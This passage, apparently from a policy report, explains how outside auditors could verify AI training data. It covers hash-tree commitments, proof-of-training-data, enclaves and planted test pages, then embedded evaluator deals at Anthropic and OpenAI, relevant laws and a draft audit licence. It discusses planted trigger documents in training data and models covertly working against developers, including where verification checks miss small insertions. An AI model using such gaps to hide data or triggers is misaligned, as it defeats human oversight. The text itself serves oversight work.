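A fingerprint published for this purpose is called a commitment. The developer computes it with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows how to find two different files that produce the same number.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets a developer prove that a document was in the corpus without revealing the whole corpus. The developer hashes each document separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one number remains. The developer publishes this number, called the root, before training. If the developer instead hashed the corpus as one file, it would have to reveal the whole corpus to prove that any one document was in it.

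Suppose a corpus has four documents, A, B, C and D, whose fingerprints are 12, 45, 7 and 30. To keep the arithmetic short, combine each pair by adding 3 times the left number to 5 times the right, then take the remainder after dividing by 97:

- A and B: 3 × 12 + 5 × 45 = 261, which leaves 67
- C and D: 3 × 7 + 5 × 30 = 171, which leaves 74
- The two pairs: 3 × 67 + 5 × 74 = 571, which leaves 86

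The developer publishes only the root, 86. A year later, an auditor asks to see C. The developer provides it, along with D's fingerprint (30) and the result for A and B (67). The auditor works out C's fingerprint, repeats the last two steps and gets 86, without seeing the other three documents. If the developer had edited C so that its fingerprint became 8, the auditor would get 4 and know that something had changed. Anyone could cheat with arithmetic this simple, but no one knows how to do so with SHA-256.

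The method works at full scale. A tree for a billion documents has about 30 levels, so the proof for one document needs about 30 numbers, which take up less than a kilobyte. A single processor hashing one gigabyte a second could hash the 45 terabytes of FineWeb in about 12.5 hours.

An auditor can take a fair sample by picking positions in the tree at random, because the developer has to show the documents at those positions and cannot substitute harmless ones. If the developer has sorted the documents by fingerprint, it can also prove that an exact text is missing by showing the two neighbouring fingerprints that the text's fingerprint would fall between. This proof would not reveal a version of the text with even one word changed.

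Sterne Kessler suggests that developers give copyright plaintiffs an index of fingerprints to compare with their own works. A developer that doesn't want to make this comparison easy can mix a secret random number into each document's fingerprint and reveal the number only for documents it shows to an auditor.

A commitment fixes what the developer hashed, but it does not show that the developer trained the model on that data, or only on that data.

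### Connecting the dataset to the model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any method that lets a developer show a verifier which data produced a model. In their approach, the developer keeps a record of the training data, its order and the code, along with copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier can rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check that each one produces a model close to the next saved copy.

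One proposed test is cheaper than rerunning training. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on than text it saw earlier. If the developer's record lists certain documents as the last ones used before a copy of the model was saved, that copy should predict them unusually well. If it doesn't, the developer may have listed data it never used.

The cheaper test is much less useful for finding data that the developer used but did not list. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that a model can remember all the declared documents in the right order and still have been trained on others. This is a serious gap for a safety auditor, because a few hundred undeclared documents may be enough to plant a trigger.

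Liu and Sharma's own system records every update to the model during training. The verifier starts with a copy of the initial weights. At each update, software fingerprints the weights before and after the change, and the documents that caused it. The fingerprint of the weights after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to insert an extra update between them. The software also reruns randomly chosen updates to check that the listed documents produce the recorded change. The finished record lets a verifier ask whether training used a particular text, such as a test question, without the developer having to publish the corpus.

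Tests of the system covered language models with 100 million to about two billion weights. On the largest, it made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. That overhead is reasonable for an academic project, but a developer spending $1 billion on training might have to spend up to $190 million more if its costs rose in proportion to the time. Nobody has shown that the overhead stays the same for models hundreds of times larger.

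The random checks work best against large-scale cheating. Suppose the software reruns 1% of updates and the auditor relies on that check alone. The chance that it misses all of *k* false updates is 0.99^*k*, which is under 1% for 500 false updates but about 90% for ten. Rerunning more updates raises the chance of catching a small number but takes more computation. The faster version of the system also assumes that the developer cannot imitate or alter a protected program running on the developer's own machines, so it still requires some trust.

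Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct while keeping its inputs secret, require less trust. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies them to a method based on decision trees and sets out three guarantees. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the agreed procedure creates the model. The proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond their commitments.

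These proofs are still far too slow for the largest models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that proving one training step of a small model that recognises handwritten digits took 16.7 seconds, about 11 times as long as the step itself. Liu and Sharma cite a newer method that takes just under a second per update for a model with ten million weights. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion weights would need about a day per update, and training involves many thousands of updates.

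Some researchers have reduced the computation required by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a protocol for later training that adjusts only a limited set of weights. The developer commits to a hash tree of the training examples. For each update, it proves that the examples came from the tree and that it calculated the change correctly. It then combines these proofs into one short proof. The protocol could cover the stage in which a developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but not the main phase, in which the model learns most of its biology. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove that a model was trained on an approved dataset, regardless of how the developer carried out the training. That could help a hospital show that it used only authorised records, but approval is weak evidence of whether the documents are dangerous.

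### Proving that a search covered all the data

When EleutherAI ran OpenMined's search, the evaluator could not confirm that the search had used the promised data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which addresses this problem by having the developer first commit to the dataset and the weights and prove that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can later request any calculation on the committed data, such as the number of documents that mention a certain virus, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. The auditor never sees the documents. The main obstacle is again the computation required, since the developer has to prove both the training and the search.

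A secure enclave could do this much faster. The developer would load the corpus into the enclave, which would hash every document and compare the resulting root with the published one. If the two matched, the enclave would run the auditor's program and sign a statement containing the root, the program's fingerprint and the result. If the developer had removed 200 embarrassing documents just before the audit, the roots would differ and the enclave would not run the auditor's program.

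This would mean reading tens of terabytes at least once, which a large developer could easily do. The guarantee would depend on the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company, as it did in the test of Google's Gemini model. Someone would also have to check the auditor's program for the guarantee to hold, because an enclave will run a search as written even if it looks for the wrong words.

Developers could go further and train models inside enclaves, with the hardware signing a record of each group of documents as the model processed it. These records would connect the data to the weights without anyone rerunning the training. The whole training cluster would need suitable chips, and there seems to be no public example from a leading developer.

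### Planted test records

An auditor can also look for documents that ought to be in the data. Mixing known dangerous documents into a copy of the corpus measures how well a search works, not whether the developer supplied the whole corpus. To check for missing data, the auditor has to place test documents before the developer collects its data.

The auditor could publish several hundred harmless pages on unrelated websites, each page containing a sentence that appears nowhere else. The web servers would record each visit by the developer's crawler. If the crawler downloaded 50 of the pages, all 50 should appear in the raw data, though filters might remove some from the final mixture.

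If the developer had left out a random 10% of its web data, the chance that all 50 pages would still be there is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If it had left out only 0.1%, the chance would be about 95%. The test therefore detects large omissions reliably but usually misses small ones. It costs little beyond web hosting, but the auditor has to start months before the audit and keep the pages secret from the developer.

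An auditor can't use pages on the open web to test for data that came from somewhere else. A pirated book collection would contain none of the auditor's sentences, so a developer could leave it out of the data it shows the auditor and still show all 50 pages. An auditor could ask publishers or data suppliers to include marked documents in what they sell, but couldn't arrange this with a pirate library.

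### Data left out before the commitment

An omission is hardest to detect when the developer makes it before publishing the root of the hash tree. If the developer leaves a collection out of the tree and trains on it anyway, later searches of the committed data will be accurate but won't cover that collection. A full proof of training would expose the omission, because the committed documents alone would not produce the model's weights. Until such proofs work for the largest models, an auditor has to search the committed data for passages that the model reproduces. This will miss many omitted books, because the model reproduces too little of them to identify.

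Even a perfect proof would leave two gaps. First, it would cover only data used in training, so it couldn't show whether a developer had failed to disclose raw material that its filters removed. Second, it wouldn't trace synthetic data back to its sources. Suppose a developer trains one model on a pirated virology collection, uses that model to write a million pages of explanations, and trains a second model on those pages. The proof for the second model would correctly list the million pages but would not reveal the collection. The auditor would also need a commitment and a proof for the first model, and for any earlier model that had supplied its data.

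An auditor checking anything outside the commitment has to rely on ordinary business evidence, such as invoices from data suppliers, crawler logs, storage records and interviews with the engineers who built the dataset. A developer could withhold or alter some of this too, but it would have to keep the records consistent with one another and with its staff's memories and its suppliers' accounts.

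## Who could require access, and what an audit licence would have to say

These checks only work once a developer gives an auditor access. Scholars who mined books and journals could rely on a paid subscription, fair use or a European statutory right. An auditor of AI training data mostly depends on the developer's permission, and the developer sets the terms and can withdraw it.

### METR's access at Anthropic

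In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like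 compute or training information". Evaluators see such material and publish their conclusions. METR can therefore learn things about training that the public cannot, but there seems to be no public account of it searching Anthropic's training corpus.

Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers have to take many of its reasons on trust.

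Redaction had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains part of the difference, since rivals would want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. They would learn little from the number of virology papers a filter missed, so an audit of training data might lose less to redaction, though perhaps not if the auditor asked where the papers came from.

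### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the needs of each evaluation, includes "training and evaluation data" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI has therefore accepted in principle that outsiders can see some of this material.

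None of the four, however, has the job of searching the main training corpus for dangerous knowledge, abuse images or planted documents. Apollo is investigating whether models covertly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar conduct, and Goodfire is analysing models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. METR will see records of the model's attempts. OpenAI promised Apollo "relevant training data" but did not say who decides what is relevant.

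Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access from early December. OpenAI approves each of them, pays for the computing but not for their work, and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

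The ban on discussing internal models would be a serious problem for an audit of training data. An auditor who found planted documents in the data for an unreleased model could tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public, even if OpenAI's staff were already using the model.

OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, which is one valuable protection Apollo negotiated. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your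 blind spots". In a data audit, an engineer who remembers a deleted collection of books may be the only person who can tell the auditors about it. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and said discussions were continuing. Nightingale thought the access was too limited to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the terms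 fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's best leverage so far has been to complain in public, whoever is right about the scope.

### What the law can require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to compelling access. Developers of general-purpose models must keep for the AI Office technical documents that describe where their training data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and how many data points it contains. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand these documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A panel of independent scientists can ask it to do so. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to evaluate it, with access through an API or other technical means, "including source code".

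The Act thus covers information about training data, but Article 92 does not mention the data itself. The Commission could argue that it needs a sample of documents, or the result of a search, to judge whether a developer has reduced a biological risk as the Act requires. A developer could reply that a description of the data is enough. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, and they help an auditor only if the Commission appoints it.

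American states rely more on safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow one, report critical safety incidents, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It gives nobody a right to inspect a training corpus. But it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that falsely said it had removed dangerous biology from its data could face a penalty of up to $1 million. Its whistleblower protections might also help an employee report the false claim.

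New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. It gives auditors no right to search the data either.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Because the law resembles California's, these audits will probably focus on whether a developer follows its own framework. An auditor would have good reason to ask for the raw and filtered data if the developer claims in its framework to filter out pathogen research, but may have no basis for asking if the framework doesn't mention training data. A cautious developer could therefore avoid the question by leaving the subject out.

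The law closest to what auditors want covers social media and search engines. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for non-public data held by very large platforms, to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. The regulator checks that the researchers belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will make their results freely available. If the regulator approves the request, it orders the platform to provide access. The platform can object that the request would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to supply suitable data, and the regulator decides.

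Applications for private data under Article 40 opened on 29 October 2025, but the clearest results so far come from the article's rule on public data. That October the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. These cases show that the Commission will enforce a right of access, but platforms have more reason to resist sharing private records, which are much more sensitive than public posts. Article 40 does not cover AI training data as such. An equivalent for AI could keep the same sequence, in which a regulator vets the auditor and a developer that objects has to offer an alternative.

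### A draft audit licence

A law can give an auditor the right to access training data, but someone still has to write the rules for what the auditor may do with it. The HathiTrust Research Center's capsule terms consist of ten short clauses, backed by the policy on non-consumptive use. The table compares those rules with what an audit of training data would need.

| Clause | HathiTrust's terms | Audit licence | Change |
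|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Mostly people at member institutions, for non-commercial work | Accredited auditors, paid or unpaid, with no financial stake in the developer | Rewritten |
| Who chooses the questions | The scholar, who describes the project in advance | The auditor, who can add questions as results arrive | Carries over |
| Who reviews exports | The center, which can refuse any release | A reviewer independent of the developer and the auditor | Reversed |
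| When passages may be read | To check results, improve programs and choose short quotations | For the same purposes, plus 2,000 documents chosen at random | Carries over with an addition |
| What the data must include | No promise | All raw, filtered and final data, with a list of anything deleted or withheld | New |
| How long the data must be kept | No promise; the center can recall a capsule | Until five years after the developer retires the model | Reversed |
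| Who may publish | The scholar, using approved exports | The auditor, after 30 days and any permitted redactions | Carries over with limits |
| Who settles disputes | The center | An arbitrator whom both sides accept in advance | Reversed |

An audit licence could keep several of HathiTrust's technical rules, such as those against installing malicious software and against having the corpus and the open internet available at the same time. HathiTrust also required scholars to state the results they expected to take away. An auditor could write the same statement but give it to the independent reviewer, so the developer would not see the auditor's questions.

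An audit licence would have to drop HathiTrust's ban on commercial use, because unpaid nonprofits cannot inspect every developer each year. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation programme, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. The developer also needs some say over who enters its offices. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are reasonable, provided that the developer must explain any rejection in writing and the auditor can challenge it.

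*Questions.* HathiTrust let scholars choose their own subjects, and auditors need this freedom even more. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise recommends that auditors set their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge. Under the licence, the developer could object to a search because it would cost too much or take its systems offline, but not because it dislikes the subject. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI suggests that the licence should also name the models, stages of training and datasets it covers, because an agreement to share "relevant" data could leave both sides feeling cheated.

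*Export review.* This clause needs the biggest change. With HathiTrust's power to refuse any release, the company under audit could delete the evidence against it. The replacement could read:

> The developer may object to a release within five business days, but only on the ground that it contains instructions for causing serious harm, personal information, or a trade secret that the developer identifies to the reviewer. An unfavourable finding is not a ground for objection. The reviewer decides whether to uphold an objection.

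The five days come from the inspection rules in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and the sentence about unfavourable findings follows Apollo's agreement. The reviewer would also keep a record of every count released. An independent reviewer might have agreed with most of Anthropic's redactions in November, and so might not have let the public read much more, but readers would have had better reason to believe that the redactions protected a real secret.

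The HathiTrust Research Center's rule on reading would cover an auditor whose search for "RSV" returns mostly false alarms. The random sample is for finding fairly common problems that nobody thought to search for. If a problem affects one document in 1,000, a sample of 2,000 has about an 86% chance of including an example. Reading the sample would take about 33 hours at a minute per document. Scholars may publish short quotations, but an auditor would have to give up that right for dangerous material.

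*Completeness.* An audit depends on a promise that the data is complete, which scholars using HathiTrust had little need for. The developer should warrant that the auditor has everything the developer collected for the model, except the deletions and exclusions on an attached list, and that the published commitment covers the whole final mixture. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, and at the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now the licence has to rely partly on the developer's word and on the penalty for breaking it.

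An ordinary contract only weakly penalizes a developer that lies, because the auditor loses little money from the lie. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is also small beside the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle *Bartz*. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a large developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for supplying incorrect or misleading information, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. A false warranty should carry a similar penalty, which only a statute can impose.

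*Retention.* When HathiTrust closed its capsules, scholars could no longer rerun their work. An auditor needs to be able to return if a problem with the model appears two years later, so the licence should require the developer to keep the corpus, the filter settings and the auditor's programs. The developer could afford the storage. At $20 per terabyte a month, keeping 45 terabytes of text would cost $900 a month, and keeping ten petabytes of raw data would cost $200,000 a month, or much less on slow archive storage. Retention is harder when a court orders the developer to delete something or a person exercises a right to have their data erased. The developer should then log the deletion and, where the law allows, let the auditor run its searches first.

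The licence should also specify which model and which version of the data an audit covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. A finding about a fixed corpus stays valid longer than most, but it doesn't cover data the developer adds later.

*Publication.* In September, OpenAI listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible if publication would reveal a planted trigger to attackers. But the developer may be unable to remove the trigger without expensive retraining, so a delay that lasts until the problem is fixed could last for years. A limit of 30 days would usually give the company time to add a filter. The auditor should have the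 same right as METR to say what the developer redacted and how much it mattered. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending the complete report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. For training data audits, a regulator should always receive it, because the board may have the same legal reasons as the company's lawyers for keeping quiet.

An audited developer cannot have the final say in disputes, which HathiTrust had. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. This is better than having no appeal, but all of them belong to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. Such a body could also keep a list of arbitrators with the technical knowledge to rule within a week.

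Few developers would accept all this voluntarily. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy and clarify whether insurers must cover AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask for evidence. Either measure could persuade a developer to sign before any law requires it to, though a company that sells mainly to consumers might still refuse.

### Cost, capture and leaks

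Some developers will object to the cost, which would be small for a large company. If an auditor costs $300,000 a year, six auditors would cost $600,000 for four months. Having a small language model read the whole corpus would add about $3 million if training cost $1 billion. Engineers' time would add to that, and a hostile inspection can take a lot of it, as the news publishers' case shows. The same staff costs would burden a smaller developer more, which is a good reason to limit the duty to large companies, as the American state laws do.

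Auditing is probably limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by a shortage of money. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment protects METR from one kind of pressure, but an organisation funded by donations cannot easily grow to cover every developer.

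A more serious objection is auditor capture, in which auditors come to favour the companies they inspect. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

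The last point is the strongest. Declining payment does not make an auditor independent if it could lose next year's access by publishing a harsh report, because its work is worth reading only with that access. METR and Apollo have not behaved like captured organisations so far. METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, and Apollo criticised OpenAI within weeks of starting. Neither example shows how an auditor would behave after five years of working in the same building as the company it audits. Goodfire is in a more awkward position because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz, who cites The Information for this, also relays that Goodfire declined.

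Several clauses would reduce the danger. The accreditation body could assign auditors, so that a developer cannot choose a lenient one, and rotate them every few years. It could also collect the fees from developers and pay the auditors itself. The licence could forbid a developer to end an audit early without the arbitrator's consent. Mandatory audits would also create a profitable business for auditors, and people from METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their interest is a reason to let someone else set the number and price of audits, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

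Developers' strongest objection is that auditors could leak their secrets. METR has assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff may learn things that each company would like to know about the other, and an export review can't control what they remember. The licence could require different people to audit rival companies, bar them from joining a competitor for a year, and let only two or three members of a team read documents while the rest work with counts. An auditor who leaked could lose accreditation and with it access to every developer, which is a heavier punishment than HathiTrust could impose on a scholar. That wouldn't compensate a developer whose data recipe had already reached a competitor, so the licence should also require auditors to carry insurance for the loss.
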